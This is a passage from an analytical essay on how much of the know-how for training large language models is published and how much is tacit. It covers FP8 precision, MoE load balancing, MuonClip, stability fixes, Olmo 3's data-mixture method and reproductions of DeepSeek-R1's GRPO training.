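DeepSeek trained V3 largely in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits rather than the sixteen of the usual format, BF16. Halving the bits doubles the theoretical speed of the matrix multiplications that make up most of training and saves memory. But DeepSeek's version of FP8 can represent only eight values between one power of two and the next, so rounding errors are large.

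Outliers make the rounding worse. Engineers normally scale a whole table of numbers so that the largest one just fits the format. If one number is a thousand times larger than the rest, the others become so small that FP8 can barely represent the differences between them. DeepSeek instead scaled activations (the values passing through the network) in groups of 128 and weights in blocks of 128 by 128, so an outlier reduces precision only within its own group or block.

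Another error comes from the chip. A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products, and DeepSeek found that its H800 chips kept only about 14 bits of precision while adding. In a test with 4,096 products per sum, the largest error was almost 2%. To reduce this error, DeepSeek moved the partial sum into a 32-bit register after every 128 products. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the router and the attention operations, in a more precise format.

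DeepSeek tested its FP8 training method on two smaller models, of roughly 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, each trained on about a trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss when the same models were trained in BF16.

An outsider can copy nearly all of DeepSeek's low-precision training method. DeepSeek disclosed the group sizes, the number formats and the list of exceptions. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) notes that it later released its code for the matrix multiplications. DeepSeek also reported that training became unstable when it scaled activations in the same square blocks as weights. Some of this know-how becomes obsolete quickly. Nvidia's Blackwell chips support scaling in small groups directly, so part of DeepSeek's work only worked around the limits of one generation of hardware.

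Other teams keep finding new places where precision matters. *InfiX-V1* (2026) traced most of its loss spikes to low precision and outliers. One problem was in counting the tokens each expert had received. BF16 can't represent many large whole numbers exactly (257 becomes 256), so the counts drifted and the system for balancing the experts used the wrong numbers.

### Uneven load across experts

Without correction, a router tends to send a growing share of tokens to a few experts. An expert that gets more tokens learns more, which makes the router more likely to select it again, and eventually most of the experts contribute little. Training also slows down, because the experts sit on different chips and the whole system has to wait for the busiest one. The older remedy was to add a penalty for imbalance to the loss. A penalty strong enough to work well can make the model worse, because training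 then partly optimises for balance.

DeepSeek-V3 balances the number of tokens sent to each expert mostly without adding a term to the loss. For each token, the router gives expert *i* an affinity score s_i. The model adds a bias b_i, picks the experts with the highest values of s_i + b_i, and weights their outputs using s_i alone. After each training step, b_i is lowered by a fixed amount γ if the expert received too many tokens and raised by γ if it received too few.

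Suppose the router has to choose two of three experts with affinities of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. It would normally choose the first two. But if the first has been overloaded for a while and its bias has fallen to −0.12, its total is 0.48 and the router sends the token to the other two. The bias affects only which experts the router chooses. When the router does choose the first expert, it still weights that expert's output according to its affinity of 0.60.

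This fits in a few lines of code, and DeepSeek used the same method in V4 with γ set to 0.001. But someone still has to choose γ. If it is too small, the correction comes too late, and if it is too large, tokens may swing back and forth between experts.

In Kimi K3, Moonshot removed the need to tune an equivalent of γ, which it calls a "sensitive balancing hyperparameter". Its method, Quantile Balancing, calculates the biases directly from the distribution of router scores, so a formula replaces engineers' judgement about this setting. According to ArxivIQ's summary of the technical report, *Kimi K3*, collecting every score from every chip would be too slow, so each chip sorts its scores into a histogram of 1,000 bins and the system adds the histograms together.

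### MuonClip

An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights after each batch of data. AdamW was the standard choice for years. Independent researchers published an alternative, Muon, in 2024. Models trained with Muon learn more from each token, and Moonshot found that it substantially outperformed AdamW at equal compute. But Muon caused a problem in larger models.

Each attention head in a transformer compares tokens by multiplying a query vector from one token by a key vector from another. The result, called a logit, determines how much weight the head gives the second token when updating the first. When Moonshot trained a 53-billion-parameter model with Muon, the largest logits quickly passed 1,000. At that size, a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, and training often becomes unstable.

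Neither of the two known remedies worked for K2. Capping the logits still lets the queries and keys grow. Normalising the queries and keys was incompatible with the compressed form of attention that Moonshot adopted from DeepSeek for K2, because that design never builds the full keys during inference.

Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. After each training step, it finds the largest logit, S, in each head. If S is above a threshold τ, it multiplies both sets of weights for that head by √(τ/S). K2 used a threshold of 100, so if a head's largest logit was 400, both sets of weights would be multiplied by √(100/400), or 0.5, bringing the logit down to 100. One part of the key is shared between heads, so Moonshot left that part unchanged and applied the full correction, τ/S, to the matching part of the query.

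Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, using MuonClip, its name for the combination of Muon and QK-Clip. QK-Clip was little used for most of the run. According to *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), Chinese reading notes that cite the K2 report's appendix, 12.7% of attention heads triggered the correction at least once in the first 70,000 steps, and none did afterwards.

The published algorithm is easy to copy because it takes up half a page and includes the adjustment for shared keys, but not every model needs QK-Clip. DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4 and left QK-Clip out. The technical notes *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026) explain that V4 normalises its queries and keys, which already keeps the logits small. An engineer who knew only that Muon needs QK-Clip would have added it unnecessarily.

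### Fixes that DeepSeek could not explain

DeepSeek trained V3 without a rollback, but the loss spiked repeatedly when it trained V4. Going back to an earlier checkpoint helped for a while, but the spikes returned. V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters as V3 and used about three times as much training compute. It also had a new optimizer and a new form of attention, so scale may not have been the only cause of the spikes.

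DeepSeek noticed that the spikes always came with outliers in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse, and it found two remedies.

Normally the same version of the model processes a token and selects the experts that receive it. In one method, called Anticipatory Routing, the current version processes the token, but a version from some steps earlier selects the experts. A sudden change in the weights then can't immediately change the routing, which interrupts the feedback between the two. Training is about 20% slower while Anticipatory Routing is on, so DeepSeek built a detector that responds to a spike by rolling training back a short distance, turning the method on for a while and then returning to normal training. The OPT engineers had to make such decisions themselves during a run.

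The other remedy limits the outliers directly. Each expert contains a function called SwiGLU, which multiplies two numbers, so two large inputs produce a very large output. DeepSeek restricted one input to between −10 and 10 and capped the other at 10, so no output can be larger than about 100.

Both remedies worked without making the model worse, but DeepSeek says that why they work remains "an open question for now". DeepSeek could write the procedures down, so they aren't quite tacit knowledge, but it lacks an explanation that would let another team predict when the remedies will fail.

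The SwiGLU limit is easier to copy than Anticipatory Routing because DeepSeek gives the exact numbers for it. DeepSeek's description of Anticipatory Routing doesn't specify how old the earlier version of the model should be, how large a spike should trigger the detector or how long the mode should stay on. Another team would have to find these values by trial and error, and it may not have a cheap model to test them on that becomes unstable in the same way.

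The SwiGLU limit has already spread, at least partly by copying. DeepSeek credits it to OpenAI, whose open-weight gpt-oss models of August 2025 included one, so a frontier lab's stability trick reached its followers through a model release. *InfiX-V1* added a similar limit partway through its run, after seeing spikes. The loss rose briefly, then fell below that of the run without the limit. K3 uses a different function with a built-in bound that also works out to 100, according to ArxivIQ's summary.

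### Settings that stop working at scale

The best learning rate for a small model is usually too high for a large one, so a team can't simply tune the small model and reuse its settings. Researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI published a partial solution, µP, in 2022. It rescales the initial weights and learning rates in each part of the network so that the best settings stay roughly the same as the network gets wider. The researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters, used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results for GPT-3 at that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the pretraining.

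When Moonshot and DeepSeek switched to the Muon optimizer, they rescaled its updates to be about as large as AdamW's. DeepSeek said it did this to reuse the learning rates it had already tuned for AdamW. It also published the main settings for V4, including peak learning rates of 0.00027 for the smaller model and 0.0002 for the larger one. These settings are very useful to someone training a similar model, but they become less reliable the more that model's design differs from V4's.

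A published design can fail at larger scale. Transformers have residual connections, which carry a signal past each layer so that it doesn't get lost in a deep network. A method called hyper-connections widens this path into several streams and lets the model learn how to mix them. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when many of these layers were stacked. If each layer amplifies the signal by 10%, for instance, the signal grows more than 300-fold over 61 layers.

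DeepSeek's remedy was to require the numbers in each mixing table to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to one. The layers can then average the streams but never amplify them, no matter how many layers there are. DeepSeek understands why this fix works, which is not true of V4's other fixes, so there is good reason to expect it to work elsewhere.

Hugging Face's faults were more ordinary. After the storage problem, SmolLM3's training speed still dropped at intervals. The program that fed data to the model was building an index that grew with the planned number of steps, and the test runs had been too short for this to matter. The engineers switched to another program, and the loss became noisy. They recognised the pattern from a bug years earlier, in which a long stretch of text from one document could fill a whole batch. They shuffled the data again, which took about an hour.

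The last fault appeared after two days of training. At about one trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was doing worse than SmolLM2 had at the same point, even though SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion parameters. SmolLM3 was too large for one chip, so engineers had split its matrices between two. A bug gave both chips the same random seed, so their halves of the matrices started with correlated weights. The loss kept falling and the benchmark scores kept rising, but more slowly than they should have. Hugging Face added each chip's number to its seed and restarted the run from the beginning.

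Any engineer could copy that fix in a minute, but finding the fault was much harder. Hugging Face's small tests had missed it because they used the same faulty split, and their results looked reasonable. The team noticed only because it had kept checkpoints from an earlier model trained on a similar recipe. A newcomer with the same code and data would have had no earlier model for comparison, and might well have trained for the full month without noticing the fault.

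This seems to be the strongest evidence in these documents that experience matters. Some of that experience was in people's heads, like the memory of the old shuffling bug, and some was in saved files.

### What the experiments cost

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It stated that this figure excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", but many people took it as the cost of developing the model.

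DeepSeek hasn't published how much compute its experiments took in total, but one of them gives an idea of the scale. To decide whether to use FP8, one of many such decisions, it trained the larger of its two test models in both FP8 and BF16. If that model used 21 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek-V2 did, the two runs together took about 8% as much compute as training V3. For SmolLM3, ablations and debugging took more than 160,000 chip-hours, according to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a blog post about the playbook. This was over half as much as the final run. Epoch AI found that experiments take up most of the compute at companies that train frontier models.

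A team that reads the V3 report learns the result of the FP8 experiment without having to run it, but doesn't learn the results of experiments that failed. The DeepSeek and Moonshot reports do contain some negative results, so Hugging Face slightly overstates the problem when it says of published research that "those reports only show what worked". Moonshot, for example, found that doubling the number of attention heads lowered the loss by only 0.5–1.2%, while increasing the computation needed to run the model at long context lengths by 83%. But the failures that developers publish nearly always help to justify a design they chose. Reports rarely mention an idea that a team tried for three months and dropped.

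These unpublished failures could be valuable to a follower. If a lab tests ten ideas and two work, a rival that reads about the two still has to decide whether to spend compute on the other eight. Someone who had worked at the lab could tell the rival that those eight failed, so this knowledge is secret rather than tacit.

However, a negative result is often less general than it looks. QK-Clip was necessary for K2 but redundant for V4, and an idea that fails in one team's code may fail because of a bug. Results from small experiments may also not hold in larger runs. Moonshot's largest experiment on attention heads used 9 × 10^20 FLOP, while K2 took about 3 × 10^24, more than 3,000 times as much. Lists of past failures therefore probably become less useful as models grow.

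### How much is still tacit

Hugging Face calls training language models "a learning-by-doing discipline". It argues that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that does so every year, citing Qwen and DeepSeek as teams that release models often. It also thinks that two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, given enough compute. If both claims are right, practice does build skill, but a rival would need to hire very few people to get it.

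Moonshot and DeepSeek have copied from each other, which suggests that less of the knowledge is tacit than it was for Collins's laser builders, none of whom succeeded from written sources alone. Moonshot based K2's design closely on DeepSeek-V3, kept the same number of layers, and published its model seven months after the V3 report. DeepSeek then adopted the Muon optimizer, which Moonshot had shown could work at the trillion-parameter scale. Much of the knowledge built into training software is also public. Hugging Face lists K2 among the models trained with Megatron-LM, a free training system with about 93,000 lines of core code.

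This evidence has two weaknesses. Moonshot and DeepSeek are both Chinese companies, so their engineers may have learned from each other through conversation or hiring as well as from papers. Both teams had also trained large models before, so the copying shows only that experts can learn from other experts' reports, which is much easier than learning from a report without prior experience. A first-time team training a trillion-parameter model from published work would be a much better test, but none of these cases involves such a team.

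Know-how about stability probably explains little of the lag. DeepSeek stabilized V4's training but still estimated that the model was three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. Moonshot described K3's training as stable but said the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Any advantage frontier labs have in pretraining knowledge is more likely to be in how much they get out of each unit of compute. Moonshot says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which came out a year earlier, but it credits the gain to architecture, training methods and data together. Others can copy the architecture from the released model, but the data recipe is much harder to recover.

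## Data mixtures: the fully open recipe of Olmo 3

A data mixture is easier to keep secret than an architecture, because anyone running a released model has to know its architecture. Outsiders can test whether a model has memorized a particular passage, but they can't reliably tell from the weights what share of the training text was code.

Technical reports show the same imbalance. DeepSeek published V3's expert counts, number formats and load-balancing method. It disclosed little more about the data than the total of 14.8 trillion tokens and an increase in the share of mathematics and code. Moonshot lists four kinds of text in Kimi K2's training data and explains how it rewrote some of it, but doesn't give the proportions. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens and used small models to choose the mixture, which it hasn't published.

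Developers have good reasons to keep their training data and mixtures secret. If Patel and Han are right that better data have saved more compute than better model recipes, the mixture is a more valuable secret than the model recipe. Publishing the data would also show copyright holders which of their works the developer had used.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes its training data. Its paper *OLMo* (2024) said that documentation of training data often lacked the detail needed to reproduce the data. In November 2025 Ai2 released Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, along with the training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs. Outsiders can therefore train the model again from scratch, or change one ingredient and measure the effect, which they couldn't do with the weights alone. Ai2 also released the 9 trillion tokens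 of cleaned text from which it drew its 6-trillion-token mixture, so others can draw a different mixture from it.

### Cleaning the web

Most of Olmo 3's text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents collected between 2013 and 2024. They used simple rules to remove spam, very short and very long documents, pages with too few letters or too much internal repetition, and non-English text. This left about 15% of the documents. Renting the computers for this step cost only about $11,300.

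The same page often appears in many crawls. Deleting exact copies cut 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. A second pass removed near-copies, such as pages that differed only in their headers or footers, and left 9.8 billion. A third pass deleted long passages that recurred across documents, removing another 14% of the text.

Two small classifiers then sorted the remaining documents. One assigned each document to one of 24 topics, and the other scored its quality by how closely it resembled a set of explanations and chatbot conversations rather than ordinary web text. Ai2 divided each topic into 20 quality levels, which gave it 480 bins to draw from.

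### Choosing proportions with small models

Training a 32-billion-parameter model on many different mixtures would have taken too much compute, so Ai2 experimented on tiny models. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a "swarm" of models with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens drawn from the data sources in different random proportions. By the usual formula, one such run takes about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, or one two-millionth of the compute for pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model. The paper recommends at least 3(m + 1) runs for m sources.

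Models this small fail nearly every mathematics and coding test, so counting right answers would reveal nothing. Chen and colleagues instead measure bits per byte, which is how surprised a model is by the correct answer. Lower is better. For each of 52 tests, they fit a formula that predicts the score from the proportions:

predicted score = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₘpₘ)

Here p₁ to pₘ are the shares of the sources, c is a floor, and each a shows how strongly a source raises or lowers the score. A program then searches through mixtures, including ones nobody has trained a model on, for the one with the lowest average predicted score.

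The amount of available text limits which mixtures the search can choose. If source j has Nⱼ tokens, the full run uses R tokens, and the developer repeats a source at most k times, then the source's share pⱼ can't exceed kNⱼ/R.

The following example uses invented numbers. A developer has two sources, web text and code, and trains three small models with 10%, 30% and 50% code. It tests them on coding and on general questions.

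| Share of code | Coding | General questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (trial) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.875 |
| 30% (trial) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 50% (trial) | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 40% (predicted) | 0.54 | 1.04 | 0.79 |
| 20% (predicted) | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

The coding score has a floor of 0.40, and its distance from the floor halves with every 20 extra percentage points of code (0.40, 0.20, 0.10). The score on general questions has a floor of 0.90, and its distance doubles with each of the same steps (0.05, 0.10, 0.20). If s is the percentage of code and x = 2^((s − 10)/20), the two distances add up to 0.40/x + 0.05x. This sum is smallest when x = √8, which corresponds to 40% code, a share none of the trial models used.

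Suppose the full run needs 1,000 billion tokens, but the developer has only 50 billion tokens of code and won't make more than four passes over them. Code can fill at most 200 billion tokens, or 20% of the run. The predicted average gets worse the further the share of code is from 40%, so the developer should use the full 20%. If it allowed seven passes, the limit would be 35% and the prediction would be almost as good as at 40%.

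The limits mattered for Olmo 3 too. Ettinger and colleagues avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times. This is the mixture they ended up with:

| Source | Tokens available (billions) | Tokens in the mixture (billions) | Share | Average copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Code | 137 | 409 | 6.9% | 3.0 |
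| Mathematical web pages | 34 | 152 | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21 | 51 | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.04% | 0.7 |

Chen and colleagues found that a model with 1 billion parameters did better with a mixture slightly closer to the natural proportions of the sources than with the mixture that had the best predicted score. This is probably because an exact search tends to select mixtures for which errors in the fitted formula make the prediction too optimistic. With their best mixture, a 1-billion-parameter model needed a third as many training steps to match one trained on the natural proportions. Natural proportions are a weak baseline, though, since an experienced team would adjust them by hand.

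### Repeating good text and saving some for last

The swarm determines how much text to take from each topic but not which pages. A common approach is to keep the pages with the highest quality scores and treat them all alike. Ai2 discards the bottom 40% of each topic and repeats the better pages more often, up to seven times for the top 5%. For a page at quality percentile x (written as a fraction), the number of copies is

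f(x) = C(x − 0.4)^b × e^(λ(x − 0.4))

Ai2 picks C, b and λ so that the topic fills its share of the mixture and the best pages stay within the limit of seven. In tests on 1-billion-parameter models, this method did better than keeping only the top 50%, 30%, 10% or 5%. On coding, it scored 0.72 bits per byte, compared with 0.88 for the best of those filters.

Ai2 saves its most specialised data for a late stage called midtraining, as it had already done in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). This stage uses 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the total. To test a candidate dataset, the team continues training a partly trained model on 5 billion tokens of that dataset and 5 billion tokens of web text, then compares it with a copy that got 10 billion tokens of web text instead. It ran 80 such tests on 25 mathematics datasets and kept five of the datasets.

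Midtraining raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average on a group of mathematics tests from 48.4 to 69.7, although the average fell to about 62 after a final stage of training on long documents. The smaller model's average rose from 23.5 to 59.8 in midtraining. Ai2 also tried a mixture that raised mathematics and coding scores further, but it lowered scores on multiple-choice questions outside science by about eight points. The best mixture therefore depends on what a developer wants the model to be good at.

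Ai2 published some lessons that would otherwise count as secrets, including one about a mistake that readers can now avoid. In one experiment, the midtraining data included the special markers that separate turns in a chat. The model began to write these markers in its answers, and its score on a test of school mathematics dropped from 49 to 0.

Other choices took judgement. Ai2 fixed code at 25% of the mixture while it chose among programming languages. It ran the first round of mixing on someone else's web dataset, because its own wasn't ready, and expected the results to carry over. It found that its optimised topic proportions made no difference in midtraining, so it dropped them there. Readers can copy these decisions from the paper, but they would need their own judgement if their sources or goal were different.

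### Results, and help from other models

Ai2 pretrained the larger Olmo 3 on 5.5 trillion tokens, about a sixth as many as Alibaba used for Qwen 3. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $2.75 million, including the later stages but not the experiments used to develop the recipe.

In December 2025 Ai2 followed Olmo 3 with Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry lists with the same base model. Ai2 only continued reinforcement learning for another three weeks, so the release adds no evidence about data mixtures. Olmo 3.1 scores higher than Qwen 3 32B on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition (78.1 to 70.9) and on a test of following precise instructions (68.1 to 37.3). It scores lower on competitive programming (83.3 to 90.2), logic puzzles (80.1 to 88.3) and the general-knowledge test MMLU (86.4 to 88.8).

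Olmo 3 matched a rival on many tests with a sixth of the tokens, but Epoch AI cautions that its pipeline included distillation, so the sixfold saving is an upper bound on what Ai2's own methods achieved. More than half of the midtraining mixture is synthetic. Ai2 had Qwen models rewrite web pages about mathematics and code, and included worked reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Later it trained Olmo on answers from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Olmo therefore picked up some of what these models had learned from their own, much larger datasets, which are not included in its token count.

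Ettinger and colleagues think the smaller Qwen 3 models have more knowledge than Olmo 3 7B mainly because Alibaba distilled them from its largest model.

A comparison with Stanford's Marin 32B, which is also fully open, is more informative about the choice of data. The two models are the same size and were trained on similar numbers of tokens. Olmo 3's base model averages 61.9 on the mathematics tests and Marin's 49.3, but they score almost the same on general questions (79.8 and 80.3). Different data can therefore produce a large difference in one skill and almost none in another, even when compute is roughly equal.

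### Whether the tests were good guides

Each step of this method favours whatever raises scores on a chosen set of tests, so a poor set would lead to a poor mixture. Ai2 also aimed some of its data at particular tests. For instance, it generated 100 similar problems from each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH benchmark and used them in midtraining. MATH is one of the three tests in its mathematics average.

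Ai2 did search for leaked test questions and removed them from the midtraining data. It also kept four benchmarks aside until the models were finished. The mathematics results for the base models are a useful check:

| Base model | Mathematics tests used in development | Held-out mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 61.9 | 29.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64.7 | 40.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.2 | 30.4 |
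| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.0 | 40.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 59.5 | 35.3 |

Olmo 3 scores within three points of Qwen 2.5 on the tests that guided its development but 11 points below it on the held-out test. It also falls behind Mistral's model on that test, after beating it on the development tests. This suggests that some of Olmo 3's gain in mathematics was specific to the development tests. The evidence is limited, because Gemma shows no such difference and the other developers may have trained on data close to the held-out test. Olmo 3's full recipe is public, so outsiders can investigate this, which they can't do with Qwen.

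### Whether the proportions hold in larger models

Ai2 developed its recipe on models with at most 7 billion parameters and then applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model. Pretraining that model took about 1,800 times as much compute as each of Ai2's largest from-scratch data experiments, which used 1-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens. The larger model performed well, so the recipe still worked at that size, but nobody knows whether another mixture would have worked better.

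Chen and colleagues tested transfer across a smaller gap in model size. They trained small models and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared how the mixtures ranked. The rankings from 30-million-parameter models closely matched those from the larger models, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. For 1-million-parameter models, the correlation was only 0.73. Even 0.90 may overstate how useful the small models are, because a high correlation can come from separating bad mixtures from decent ones, while a developer needs to choose among several good ones.

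Other recent papers disagree on whether mixtures found on small models carry over to larger ones. *FastMix* (2026) cites theory and experiments in which they do. In *MergeMix* (2026), a midtraining mixture chosen on an 8-billion-parameter model beat a hand-tuned one on a 16-billion-parameter model, though that model was only twice as large. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) finds that the best mixture includes more knowledge-rich text and less mathematics and code as models grow. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) cites a proof that the best ratio of factual text to web text can shift significantly with model size, and notes that few studies have systematically tested whether results from small models transfer to larger ones.

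According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), one popular method, RegMix, assumes that the ranking of mixtures stays largely the same at every scale, while some other formulas let the best mixture depend on scale.

These findings are compatible if the ranking of very different mixtures is stable while the exact optimum drifts. A follower with only small models could then get most of the benefit, and only those who could afford larger trials would get the rest. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that many teams run their trials on mid-sized models, which many research institutes can't afford, and that tiny models tend to give misleading results on mathematics and code because they have had too little training. The right proportions are therefore another secret that is short to state but takes a lot of compute to find.

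Another, simpler reason Olmo 3's proportions would fail at a hundred times the compute is that Ai2's pool contains too little code. Suppose a developer spent that compute on ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. Code, at 6.9% of 55 trillion tokens, would make up 3.8 trillion. The pool contains 137 billion tokens of code, so the model would train on each file about 28 times, far beyond the limit of seven. The developer would have to find, buy or generate more code and then work out how useful it was, which Ai2 has never had to do at such a scale.

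## Reinforcement learning: rebuilding the steps missing from DeepSeek-R1's report

Ai2 published everything about how it made Olmo 3. DeepSeek published less about R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, so outsiders who wanted to reproduce the training had to work out the rest. Some of them wrote down what they had to add, and their accounts show what kind of know-how was missing.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained by RL alone. DeepSeek started from the base model of V3, gave it problems with checkable answers and rewarded correct answers. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The report gives the formula for the RL algorithm, GRPO. But DeepSeek released no training code, and about a week later Hugging Face's *Open-R1* listed what was still unknown, including how DeepSeek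 had collected its problems and which settings worked best.

Many groups tried to fill the gaps. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists projects from Hugging Face, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Berkeley, among others. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, provides the most useful comparison because the team had an exact score to match. DeepSeek had also run its method on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that anyone can download, and scored 47 on AIME 2024. The DAPO team ran GRPO on the same base model and scored 30.

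### How GRPO works

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization. The model writes a group of G answers to each question, and a grader gives each answer a reward r. The advantage of an answer measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the other answers less likely.

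Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58.

| Answer | Length in tokens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0 | −0.58 |

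If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so a right answer changes the model more when right answers are rare.

The rest of the algorithm deals with answers that are slightly out of date. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches of 512, with one update for each batch. By the last update, the model had already changed 15 times since it wrote the answers. GRPO keeps track of this with a ratio, ρ, which is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximises

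J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here |oᵢ| is the length of answer i, and t runs over its tokens. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. D measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier version, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

If a token in the right answer had a probability of 0.10 and ε is at its usual value of 0.2, raising the probability to 0.12 raises ρ to 1.2 and the token's term in the sum from 1.73 to 2.08. Above 0.12 the term stays at 2.08, so training stops pushing the token's probability up until the next round of answers.

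### Raising the score from 30 to 50

Yu and colleagues found several faults in their first run. The grading was noisy, training was unstable, and the model's answers to a question soon became nearly identical. They dropped the penalty for drifting, since a reasoning model is supposed to end up far from where it started, and then made five changes:

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
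| + ignore answers that were cut off | 36 |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + penalise long answers gradually | 41 |
| + average the loss over tokens | 42 |
| + drop groups with identical scores | 50 |
| DeepSeek's own run | 47 |

Two of the changes concern overlong answers. Training has to cut answers off at some length, and the first run punished every answer that reached the limit, even if its reasoning was sound. Yu and colleagues first left the cut-off answers out of the calculation. They later added a penalty that rises linearly from zero at 16,384 tokens to a full point at 20,480.

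The change to clipping keeps the answers varied. When ε is 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to only 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted because its limit of 1.08 is above the maximum probability of 1. The model therefore puts more probability on tokens it already favors and rarely learns an unusual step that worked. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. They left the lower limit alone because loosening it would let training push unlikely tokens down to zero.

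Averaging over all tokens at once gives long answers more weight. GRPO first averages within each answer, so the four answers in the example count equally, and a token in the rambling fourth answer counts a tenth as much as one in the second. As a result, training does little to discourage repetition and gibberish in long answers. If the average runs over all 16,000 tokens instead, the fourth answer gets 62.5% of the weight. This change added only one point, but it made training more stable.

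The last change had the largest effect. Yu and colleagues discarded every group in which the answers were all right or all wrong, and kept sampling questions until the batch was full. The advantages in such a group are all zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. These groups become more common as the model improves, so without the change, the useful part of each batch would shrink.

They published on 17 March 2025, about eight weeks after R1 came out, and released their code and 17,000 problems. Their run passed DeepSeek's score with half as many updates, although that count excludes the work of generating answers they later discarded.

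The table doesn't reliably show how much each change contributes alone, because each was tested on top of the earlier ones. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth more than three points. DeepSeek may never have encountered some of the faults. Its run on Qwen allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, so probably fewer were cut off.

The choice of base model limits what this success proves. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that most reproductions of R1-Zero used Qwen2.5, whose base models can already follow instructions and reflect on their own work. The comparison between 50 and 47 is still fair because both runs started from the same model, but the recipe might do worse with a different base model.

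DeepSeek says something similar about V3. Its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, along with some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it included unintentionally. As a result, the base model could already produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Making an RL recipe work therefore depends partly on know-how about pretraining data.

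### A secret that is one number

DeepSeek has since disclosed much more. The *Nature* version of its report, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), has a supplement with chapters on training details and infrastructure, and DeepSeek revised the original report in January 2026.

According to the revised *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek set the clipping parameter ε to 10, rather than the usual 0.2, in the first RL stage of R1. At 10, a token's probability can rise to eleven times its previous value before clipping stops it, and the lower limit of −9 never applies because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. DeepSeek warns that a lower ε can exclude many tokens from learning and make the model worse, while a higher one may cause instability. It credits the large value to one researcher, Zhibin Gou.

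Yu and colleagues were right to raise the clipping value, but they raised it only from 0.2 to 0.28. DeepSeek doesn't give the value for its run on Qwen, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 17-point gap clipping explains. Still, the clipping value is a secret in the strict sense, because Gou could have passed it on in a sentence and it can't be worked out from R1's weights.

GRPO simplifies PPO, an older algorithm that needs a second model to estimate advantages. When DeepSeek compared the two on a small model, PPO did much worse than GRPO with one setting at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but almost as well with it at 1.0. A team that tried only the default could have wrongly concluded that PPO doesn't work for this purpose.

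### What raises the ceiling

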